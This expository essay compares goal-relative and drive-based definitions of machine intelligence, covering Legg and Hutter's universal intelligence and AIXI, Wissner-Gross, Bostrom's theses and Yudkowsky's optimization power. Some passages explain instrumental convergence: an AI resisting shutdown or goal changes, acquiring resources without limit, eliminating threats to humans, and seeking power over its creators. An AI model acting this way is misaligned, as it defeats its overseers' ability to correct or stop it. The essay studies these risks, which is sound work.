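# Defining machine intelligence by goal achievement or by a built-in drive

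## What the two kinds of definition say

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of machine intelligence, the intelligence of computer programs, robots and other artificial systems. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews six candidates, including IQ test scores, learning efficiency and the ability to predict, and proposes another.

Definitions of machine intelligence differ in a way that matters a good deal to the debate about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some authors use a goal-relative definition, which measures intelligence by how well a machine can achieve a goal, whichever goal that is. This leaves open what goals the system has. Others use a drive-based definition, under which being intelligent consists in pursuing one particular quantity or end, such as keeping future options open or keeping oneself in existence. A highly capable system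 that pursues neither its future options nor its survival is intelligent under a goal-relative definition, but may not be under a drive-based one.

### Agents, environments and goals

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. When a dog learns to sit, for example, the dog is the agent, the thing that acts. Its environment is everything that receives its actions and returns something to it, including the kitchen, the trainer and the bag of treats. The environment returns observations, such as the sound of the trainer's voice, and rewards, which signal how good the agent's situation is at that moment. For the dog the reward is a treat, and in a computer model it is a number.

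Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used animal training to explain why they express goals through reward. An engineer could build a goal into the agent, but that would permanently tie the agent to one goal. Telling the agent its goal in words works for people but hardly at all for dogs, and a general theory of machines cannot assume that every machine understands language. A reward signal avoids both problems. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the trainer decides what earns it, for example by rewarding a dog for sitting one day and for rolling over the next. The dog's goal in the narrow sense is always to get treats, while its goal in the broad sense is whatever the trainer chooses. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) also defines the agent's ultimate goal by its total reward over time.

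Suppose that during the lesson the dog cares only about eating treats. Eating treats is then its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake. Sitting is an instrumental goal because the dog sits only to get treats, and it will lose interest in sitting once they run out. Coming to the kitchen when the bag rustles is also an instrumental goal, but a more widely useful one, because it helps with any trick the trainer might have in mind.

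Here, saying that a program "wants" to win means only that its choices help it win, not that it has feelings.

### Two short definitions

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter based their definition of intelligence on about 70 existing ones, which they listed in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007): 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional or expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The definitions look varied. For example, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure, while the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems. But Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, it is related to the agent's ability to succeed or profit with respect to some goal, and it depends on how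 well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into one sentence, which defines intelligence as a measure of how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave learning, reasoning and understanding out of that sentence. They treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whatever they are in a given machine, and an agent that lacked them would do badly across many environments anyway.

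The sentence also doesn't specify a goal. Several entries in the collection had already left the goal open. Robert Sternberg, a psychologist, defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants from life, which for one person is good grades and for another a career in basketball or acting. In an older entry, the psychologist Cyril Burt excludes motivation altogether, saying that anyone who measures a child's intelligence should try to rule out the effects of zeal, interest and industry. A few entries mention a particular end. Anne Anastasi's refers to the abilities required for survival and advancement in a culture, and Kevin Warwick's to the mental ability to sustain successful life. But even these define intelligence as an ability, and a person can have all the abilities needed to survive without caring much about surviving.

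Legg and Hutter's definition requires the agent to have some goal. They allow that an agent without one might be intelligent in an abstract way, but nobody could observe its intelligence, and it would make no practical difference. They then turned their informal definition into a formula, universal intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

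The best-known short drive-based definition comes from the physicist and computer scientist Alex Wissner-Gross. His talk *A new equation for intelligence* (2013) presents a single equation and then restates it in words: "Intelligence tries to maximize future freedom of action and keep options open" (transcript from the subtitling site Amara). Freedom of action here means the diversity of futures that a system can still reach within a given period. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) gives the physics behind this definition and proposes a force that pushes a system towards states with more possible futures.

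This account involves no trainer or reward signal. Particular goals arise from the drive, and Wissner-Gross explained how with two comparisons. A traveller enters a tunnel, where there is only one way to go, because many destinations lie beyond it. An investor ties up cash for a while to have more later. Both accept fewer options now to have more afterwards, which looks to an onlooker like pursuing a goal. Legg and Hutter start from a goal and ask how well the agent serves it, whereas Wissner-Gross starts from the drive and derives the goals. In a short essay for Edge, *Intelligence As a Property*, Wissner-Gross adds that intelligence is a process that exists only over time, and that scientists should stop studying it as a static property. On that view, tool use, upright walking and social cooperation are side effects of the process.

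Other writers base intelligence on self-maintenance, whereas Wissner-Gross bases it on freedom of action. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) starts from the idea that living things keep their internal entropy, roughly their disorder, low. An organism does this partly by keeping its model of the world in agreement with its observations. It can revise the model until the model predicts what it senses, or it can seek out surroundings that already fit the model, which tend to be the ones it is well adapted to. An organism that learns such a model and acts on it behaves intelligently, so intelligence follows from staying alive. This may blur the line between intelligence and life, but the paper argues that treating them together is useful.

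### One chess program, two questions

Take a chess program that plays better than any human being and whose only final goal is to win.

A goal-relative definition lets us score a chess machine on both the quality of its play and the range of other things it can do. Legg and Hutter give IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a very high value for chess but a very low universal intelligence, because chess is all it can do. They place it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought after each observation, picks the best action nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. They remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

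Deep Blue scores low only because its range is narrow, not because its only goal was to win. A successor that could also learn new games, write software and run a business would score much higher, even if its final goal were unchanged and it did all of this only to win more chess games.

With a drive-based definition, an examiner has to find out which quantity the program's choices increase. Suppose a chess program can force checkmate in three moves by giving up its queen, and it does so at once. The sacrifice leaves it with fewer moves to choose from, and the checkmate ends the game and leaves it with none. If winning opened up further possibilities outside the game, the sacrifice could count as one of Wissner-Gross's tunnels, where a temporary loss of options leads to more options later. For a program whose whole world is the game, winning opens up no further options, so a definition based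 on keeping options open would not count the winning combination as a sign of intelligence.

Earlier in the same game the program may well have kept its pieces mobile, because mobile pieces help to win. Its moves would then look much like those of a system whose goal was mobility itself. Wissner-Gross cites game-playing programs as evidence for the drive, because the best techniques for computer Go at the time of the talk tried to maximize future options during play. The difference is whether keeping options open is the program's final goal or an instrumental one. If the favoured end is self-maintenance, the examiner checks whether the program does anything to keep itself running, which an ordinary chess program leaves to its owner.

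### Bostrom's two theses

Debates about whether intelligence is separate from goals now usually concern the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. In Bostrom's deliberately silly examples, an extremely intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimal places of pi forever, or maximizing the number of paperclips.

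Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general." To show how narrow this sense is, he borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He may be irrational, but if he is superb at working out how to get what he wants, he is highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom chose this sense because it is the most relevant one for predicting what different systems would do.

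The thesis has some qualifications. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about which agents are possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine a goal of their choosing.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resource acquisition. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this thesis contains two claims, that certain things would help many agents and that many agents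 will pursue them, and Bostrom infers the second from the first.

Omohundro (2008), an AI researcher whose work Bostrom builds on, opened a paper with a chess-playing robot that seems harmless and argued that it would be dangerous without very careful design. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, states each step of the reasoning in a sentence. A robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. If more resources would improve its play, it should try to get them, and if a change of goal would mean less chess, it should resist the change. Omohundro grants exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off.

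Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", which makes them easy to confuse with the drives in drive-based definitions. They are instrumental goals, since the robot protects itself so that it can play chess. Bostrom disliked the word for a related reason. Many people share the instrumental goal of filing a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

The argument for catastrophic risk from AI relies on the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Orthogonality means that people cannot count on a very intelligent machine to share human values, because its intelligence does not determine its goals. Instrumental convergence means that even a machine with an unrelated goal, such as calculating pi, would in many situations have reason to acquire resources without limit and eliminate threats to itself. This would put humans at risk, because they are made of resources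 and might be a threat to the machine.

A drive-based definition appears to contradict the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point is a possible agent. If intelligence consists in maximizing one's freedom of action, the axes are not independent, because becoming more intelligent means pursuing that goal more fully. A highly intelligent agent whose final goal is to count grains of sand would then be impossible by definition. Wissner-Gross concluded that the familiar story in which machines first become intelligent and then try to take over the world has the order backwards. On his account, the urge to take control of possible futures is more fundamental, and intelligence may emerge from it.

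Some recent critics of orthogonality start from evolution. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a genius paperclip maximizer is logically possible, but argues that competition would favour agents that value intelligence and open options for their own sake. It describes intelligence as "not a neutral engine you can just bolt onto an arbitrary payload." The systems theorist Francis Heylighen traces values to living things' need to keep producing and repairing themselves. Large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots, have no such need, but *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) still denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to them. It argues that they absorb human values along with knowledge from human writing, and that those values let them pick out what is relevant. Heylighen argues that an intelligence without values would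 have to search through more possibilities than any physical computer could handle.

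## Intelligence as achieving goals across many environments

Legg and Hutter built the formula for universal intelligence by starting with a single environment and then working out how to combine the results from all environments.

### Reward in one environment

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment first sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action from a finite list, such as left, right, up and down. Everything sent so far makes up the history. Formally, an agent is a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter put no limits on what produces the agent's actions, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

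One example is a guessing game with two coins. Before each toss the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a player who counts the results can notice this and change the guess.

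Which of two agents is better can depend on how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn, while another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns, the first agent has a total of about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns, the first has about 900 and the second has 936.

The usual solution is to discount rewards, shrinking each one by a factor that grows with the delay. But a fixed discount rate limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan, and a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter also wanted a single definition with no adjustable setting. They therefore admit only environments whose rewards never total more than 1, so the relative weight of early and late rewards is built into each environment. The value V of an agent in an environment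 is its expected total reward there, which lies between 0 and 1.

The phrase "wide range of environments" in their short definition suggests including as many as possible. They could not include every conceivable environment, because some have no finite description and no computer could run a test in them. They therefore included only computable ones. A computable environment can still involve chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without being able to predict the result.

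### Why simple environments count more

There are infinitely many computable environments, and a finite total weight cannot be divided equally among them, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter assign the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Ordinary intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. For a measure to favour agents that prefer simple explanations, it must give simple environments more weight.

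Legg and Hutter measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A list of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a high K, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. The K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The programs run on some chosen general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.

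Each environment gets the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so each additional bit halves the weight. The weight is also the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit.

K measures how complex an environment is, not how hard it is to do well there. An elaborate world that pays the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. Legg and Hutter chose complexity to favour agents that make sensible guesses about the world, even when a sensible guess turns out badly. They imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and, for each one, asks "Yes or no?" Every yes earns the note. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player says yes without hesitation, and the stranger shoots the player, as planned from the start. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might have said no and lived. The sum includes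 this environment too, but its program needs extra code for the exception, so it gets less weight than the version in which the stranger never shoots.

The full formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward is at most 1.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist is perfect in the simplest one and useless in the other two, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

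| Environment | Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 6 bits | about 0.016 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | about 0.23 |

The specialist scores slightly higher because its one environment carries most of the weight. On another reference machine, the shortest program for A might take 6 bits and the shortest program for C only 2. The generalist would still total about 0.23, but the specialist would fall to about 0.016, reversing their order even though neither agent has changed.

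The full measure has infinitely many environments, which makes it harder for a specialist to win. If we added two environments of 6 bits each on the original machine, and the generalist again scored 0.7 in each while the specialist scored 0, the generalist's overall score would rise to just over 0.25, ahead of the specialist's.

In the full measure, the values also come from the agent's interaction with each environment. The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and has to learn which actions earn reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a series of simple agents. An agent that uses only its latest observation can't learn that an environment rewards alternating between up and down, but one that remembers its last two steps can. Neither agent has a reason to climb a playground slide, because resting at the bottom gives a small immediate reward and climbing gives none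 until the ride down. An agent that plans two steps ahead will climb. Memory and planning both raise the score, although neither is a term in the formula.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, an agent Hutter had described some years before the measure, has the highest possible universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to fit AIXI's equations.

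AIXI first assigns every computable environment a probability given by its weight. After each observation, it rules out the environments that the history contradicts and raises the probabilities of the others. It then calculates the expected total reward of every possible course of action across the remaining environments and takes the first step of the best one. Since universal intelligence is this same weighted expectation, calculated before the first turn, no other agent can score higher. AIXI can still lose to a luckier agent in a particular environment, as it probably would against the stranger with the gun.

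### The choice of reference machine

Any general-purpose computer can run a translator for any other. Changing the reference machine therefore changes K by at most the length of the translator, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for reasonable machines. But the weights shrink exponentially with K. In the worked example, a 4-bit difference changed the weights by a factor of 16. A 100-bit translator is still a very short program, but it could change a weight by a factor of 2^100.

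Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much damage the choice of reference machine can do. For any behaviour that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives a large weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent keeps to the chosen behaviour, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI that uses this machine will keep to the behaviour, provided that doing so still promises some reward. Even in an ordinary environment, it never discovers that the penalty doesn't exist, because the two environments look identical until it departs. In a game that rewards predicting bits, such an AIXI could go on getting only one bit in three right, which is worse than random guessing.

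An AIXI built with a bad reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum when measured with a different one. Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable choice of reference machine. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of two agents could change with the reference machine. They proposed using only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require short translators to and from a trusted machine, but someone would still have to choose the trusted machine. In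 *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) suggest that different machines give measures of different kinds of intelligence. For example, a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs would give a measure of chess intelligence.

This flexibility might be useful, but it also means that the weights could favour a particular goal, so the definition is neutral between goals only if the reference machine is. For example, if the machine's shortest programs all describe environments that reward staying alive, universal intelligence would mostly measure the ability to stay alive.

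### Approximating a score that nobody can compute

No program can calculate K in general. To be sure a program is the shortest, one would have to check all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell whether a program still running will ever stop. So nobody can compute an agent's exact universal intelligence or build AIXI.

Legg and Hutter answer that a definition is not a test, and they use randomness as an analogy. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although no finite set of checks can exclude every pattern. If they had defined randomness as passing a set of checks, someone could have built a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter prefer to keep the clean definition and look for better tests. They suggest replacing K with a computable measure that also accounts for a program's running time.

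Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a practical test called AIQ. They sampled random programs for a simple universal Turing machine (a minimal general-purpose computer), used the programs as environments and recorded how well various agents did. In all of their tests, the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. They tried only one reference machine, but found it somewhat encouraging that it was the first one they picked. Their result is mild evidence that an ordinary, simple machine gives a sensible ranking. It can't show that the ranking is right, because they compared it only with their own expectations.

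### Are simple environments more likely?

Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, economists who study decisions under uncertainty, object to weighting environments by simplicity. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments. But they find the word "simplicity" vague, and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Machine learning researchers have arguments for preferring simple hypotheses, but Dominitz and Manski read these as arguments about how much computation is needed and how well predictions carry over to new data, neither of which requires the truth to be simple.

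They also point out that averaging over environments is only one way to compare actions when the true environment is unknown. The maximin rule selects the action with the best worst-case result. Minimax regret selects the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what an action achieves and the best that any available action could have achieved. Both rules favour the generalist in the worked example. Its worst result is 0.7, compared with 0 for the specialist, and its largest regret is 0.3, compared with 0.7 for the specialist. The choice of reference machine doesn't affect this, because neither rule uses the weights.

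However, neither rule can distinguish between agents across the full set of computable environments unless the environments are weighted or some are excluded. One of those environments gives no reward whatever the agent does, so all agents have the same worst case. And for any agent, there are environments that reward only a long sequence of actions which that agent is very unlikely to take, so every agent's regret can come arbitrarily close to the maximum.

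Dominitz and Manski would limit the set. They regard intelligence as, broadly, the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities that neither rests on unfounded assumptions nor ignores credible information. They concede that this definition is still vague, because "realistic" and "credible" are vague. Legg and Hutter's version is at least exact once one has chosen a machine. But the objection still has force, since their formula needs weights and they have not shown that theirs match the world. It seems best to treat the weights as a convention about what to test, since a measure of competence needs nothing more.

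### Reward as a built-in goal

Suppose Bostrom's grain-counting machine takes Legg and Hutter's test, in which one environment rewards winning at chess and another rewards guessing coin flips. The machine quickly works out what each environment rewards, but it does not value reward, so it does nothing to earn any. It might score no better than a machine that had understood nothing, and no choice of weights for the environments would fix this problem.

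Alexander and Hutter make this precise by allowing rewards between −1 and 1, instead of only between 0 and 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward. Each environment then has a dual, in which every reward has the opposite sign. An agent that ignores rewards acts the same way in both, so it loses in one whatever it gains by luck in the other. If every environment has the same weight as its dual, these gains and losses cancel, and the agent's universal intelligence is exactly 0.

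The weights are equal only if the reference machine gives an environment and its dual the same complexity. Alexander and Hutter show how to convert a machine into one with this property, given a suitable encoding. Every program on the converted machine starts with an extra bit that determines whether the signs of the rewards are reversed. On such a machine, the brilliant grain-counter gets the same score as an agent that repeats one action forever.

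Legg and Hutter partly concede that their measure contains a drive of its own when they write of the agent that "in a sense its goal is fixed." A critic could say that they use reward the way Wissner-Gross used freedom of action. Both definitions pick a quantity and call an agent intelligent if it is good at increasing it, and both underrate an able agent with other interests.

The comparison is only partly fair, because freedom of action is a particular feature of the world, whereas reward can stand for anything. Some environments in the sum reward an agent for keeping its options open and others reward it for giving them up, so an agent with a high score has to do each where it is rewarded. On a symmetric machine, every environment that rewards some result has an equally weighted dual that punishes it, so the measure favours no result for its own sake. Keeping options open may still help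 an agent get reward in many environments, but then it is an instrumental goal.

The measure does require an agent to respond to reward, but this is a requirement on its behaviour, not its motives. If the grain-counter collected reward because the examiners would otherwise switch it off, it could score as well as an agent that wanted nothing else. Leike and Hutter note that even a stored list of what AIXI would do in a limited number of initial steps could come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, if the list were long enough, though such a list doesn't pursue anything. A high score is therefore good evidence of competence, subject to the choice of machine, but a low score may mean either incompetence or indifference to reward. Burt wanted examiners to rule out the effects of zeal, and the formula cannot do this.

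#### Agents that seek punishment

An agent can also be highly responsive to reward and still score very badly. For any agent, we can make a copy that treats every reward as a punishment and every punishment as a reward. The copy uses all of the original's skill to collect punishments, and on a symmetric machine its score is exactly the negative of the original's. Leike and Hutter make the same point with an agent they call AIXI's "twin sister", which minimizes expected reward. They observe that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high.

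Alexander and Hutter consider measuring an agent's intelligence by the absolute value of its score. They compare the punishment seeker to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test. That is as difficult as getting every question right, so the person may well have done it deliberately. They say this version would fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis better, because it allows a very intelligent agent to want the opposite of what the examiner rewards. They don't choose between the original score, which measures performance, and the absolute value, which measures how consistently an agent can push reward to either extreme.

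Taking the absolute value of the score helps an agent that wants the reverse of reward, but not one that wants something unrelated, such as the grain-counter, whose score stays at 0. An agent that tosses a coin at the start of each run and then skillfully pursues either reward or punishment also averages 0, even though it is highly capable in every run. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls an agent self-dual if swapping rewards and punishments would not change how it acts, which is true of both these agents. More generally, an agent's dual acts as that agent would if rewards and punishments were swapped. The paper proves that a weighted intelligence measure gives every self-dual agent 0 if and only if it gives every agent's dual the exact negative of that agent's score. So if agents that ignore reward are to score 0 on such a measure, skilled punishment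 seekers must get negative scores.

#### Replacing reward with other goals

Legg and Hutter recognized that putting reward in the environment was a simplification. When a person touches a hot stove, the pain arises in the person, not in the stove. They thought a more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent. For convenience, they made the goal system part of the environment. They didn't want to give the agent control over it, because a perfect agent could then award itself the maximum reward forever.

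In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalize AIXI so that environments don't need to send rewards. They give AIXI a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history according to how good that history is. The grain-counter's utility function could give higher numbers to histories in which it has counted more grains. AIXI then weighs environments and plans ahead as before, but it chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which a history's utility is the sum of its discounted rewards.

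The utility function has to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future make hardly any difference to the total. Otherwise, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a reward only once, and gets 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. It should collect the reward at some point, but at every step it would do better to wait for the next one. They prove that a best policy exists for continuous utility functions.

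Designers also have to decide how to value histories that break off. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, which researchers often interpret as a chance that the agent dies. A designer who uses a utility function can specify the value of a life cut short. With rewards, that value depends on the scale chosen. Alexander and Hutter compare this to a slot machine. If it always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, a player should never leave, but if it always pays between −1 and 0 dollars, the player should quit immediately. Similarly, a reward maximizer that can end the interaction has a reason to continue if all rewards are positive and to stop if all are negative. Whether such an agent tries to preserve itself therefore depends on the reward scale its designer chose, not on its intelligence. This counts against treating self-maintenance as part of intelligence, at least for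 agents of this idealized kind.

Wyeth and Hutter were partly concerned with safety. They say that AIXI's pursuit of reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, no matter what they rewarded. This tendency can be compared with empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its later states. A different utility function might not prevent power-seeking, since many goals give an agent reasons to seek power (instrumental convergence). But it would let people specify the goal separately from the rest of the agent.

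This separation suggests that reward seeking can be removed from AIXI. AIXI's competence comes from its weighted mixture of environments and its planning, which work with any continuous utility function. But removing reward makes agents harder to compare. In the original measure, each environment rewards something different, so the score shows how well an agent achieves many different goals. An agent with a utility function has the same goal in every environment. Its expected utility shows how well it serves that goal, but there is no common scale for comparing it with an agent that has a different goal. Optimization power, Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of how small a share of possible outcomes would have been at least as good as the one achieved, needs no reward signal but still requires a ranking of outcomes.

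### The score in Google DeepMind's account of superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after it reaches human level. Its 14 authors include Legg, Hutter and Wyeth. The report uses universal intelligence, which it calls the Legg-Hutter score, to give its terms some formal grounding. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every area of human activity. In the report's example, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. The scale ends with Universal AI, or AIXI, the theoretical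 agent with the maximum score.

They say their use of the score is "not literal", and they don't calculate it for any system. The score supports their view that intelligence lies on a continuum, so they don't need an exact threshold for AGI or ASI. It also describes precisely how systems compare as the range of tasks widens. A specialized system may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but as the set becomes broader, AIXI must eventually come out ahead, provided it has had the same training data.

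They also use AIXI to assess current methods. Training a large model to predict text from the internet can be seen as a rough approximation of how AIXI predicts, and AIXI's design suggests adding explicit planning. On this basis, they argue that present methods could reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but they call the arguments for this incomplete and inconclusive.

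This account defines intelligence relative to a given goal. The definitions of AGI and ASI cover only how well a system performs, so they don't specify what it would pursue if nobody gave it a task. Universal AI still maximizes reward, but the reward function is part of the task and could reward almost anything, including cooperation with others.

Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can compute AIXI or the score. Some algorithms approximate AIXI more closely as they get more computing power, but the brute-force ones need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. They also note that AIXI can't represent itself or another AIXI as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. They cite a 2025 extension of the theory by Meulemans and colleagues that addresses this second limit by letting agents reason about other universal agents.

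They also accept that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for systems meant to be useful in this one. Strictly limiting the measure to tasks of present or future interest to humans would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. A softer option is to choose a reference machine that gives such tasks more weight. The choice of machine is often considered irrelevant in theory, but Genewein and colleagues think it may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor or agent on it.

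## Intelligence as the power to steer outcomes

Universal intelligence scores an agent on rewards that an examiner sets. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a measure based on the agent's own preferences and how unlikely its results would have been by chance. He sketched it in the blog essay *Optimization* (2008) and developed it a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

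Yudkowsky's optimization power measures how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a car, and even rearranging the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always make the car worse. The Corolla isn't the best possible car, because some arrangements would be faster or safer, but its designers still had to hit a tiny target among all the possible arrangements.

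### Counting bits

The measure needs a preference ranking, which orders the possible outcomes from most to least preferred by the system. It also needs a baseline measure, which gives each outcome a share of the total, such as the probability that it would have happened without any steering. With a finite number of equally likely outcomes, we can count them.

To score a result, we add up the shares of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, then turn the sum into bits:

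Optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

A result in the top half scores 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit, so a one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits. Yudkowsky used logarithms because real targets are often far smaller than one in a million. Someone shuffling the letters of a book would need vastly more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

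Bits measure how rare a result is, not how important it is. Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two positions, one that saves the world and one that destroys it. Forcing the switch into the right position takes only one bit.

### The choice of baseline

Suppose a delivery company's planning program can choose from 1,024 routes, all equally likely under the baseline, and ranks them by speed. It picks the fourth fastest. Four routes, including the chosen one, are at least that fast. They make up 4/1,024, or 1/256, of the routes, so the program scores 8 bits.

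The company then loads a bigger map, which adds 1,047,552 slower routes through neighbouring regions. The program picks the same route as before, so the van follows the same streets and arrives at the same time. However, four routes out of 1,048,576 are now at least as good, which is 1 in 2^18, so the score is 18 bits.

The extra 10 bits come entirely from the baseline. The higher score seems fair if the program had to search through a million bad routes to avoid them, but it seems inflated if no planner would ever have considered those routes. The number is the same in both cases, so a score in bits means little until someone specifies which outcomes were possible and how likely each was.

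Comparisons are more stable when two systems rank outcomes the same way. A weaker planner that picks the 512th fastest route would go from 1 bit on the small map to 11 on the big one, so the better planner would still be 7 bits ahead. But suppose a tour company's program ranks slow, scenic routes highest and picks the fourth slowest of the original 1,024. It also scores 8 bits on the small map, but on the big map more than a million routes are slower still, and the same choice scores about 0.001 bits. The choice of baseline can therefore favour one goal over another, as the choice of reference machine can in universal intelligence.

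In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott and colleagues use as their baseline a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. If the distant routes have a negligible default probability, adding them to the map makes almost no difference.

We still have to choose the default, which one commenter on the essay thought was the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A default distribution that reflects this already contains a judgment about which tasks are hard, and the measure was supposed to provide that judgment. The objection seems right for comparisons between different tasks, but it matters less when two systems face the same task, like the two delivery planners.

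The default also has to leave out the agent whose power we want to measure. A passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport already expects to arrive, so if the default included everything the passenger believes, the friend would get hardly any credit for getting them there. The passenger has to imagine the friend turning at random instead. That is easy enough here, but nobody has a general method for removing one agent from a picture of the world while keeping everything else.

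### Rankings and amounts

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second best of three gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. MacDermott and colleagues wanted a measure that also used how much better one outcome is than another, which a utility function provides. They hoped to turn optimization from a vague notion into a quantity that means the same thing everywhere, as Claude Shannon had done for information.

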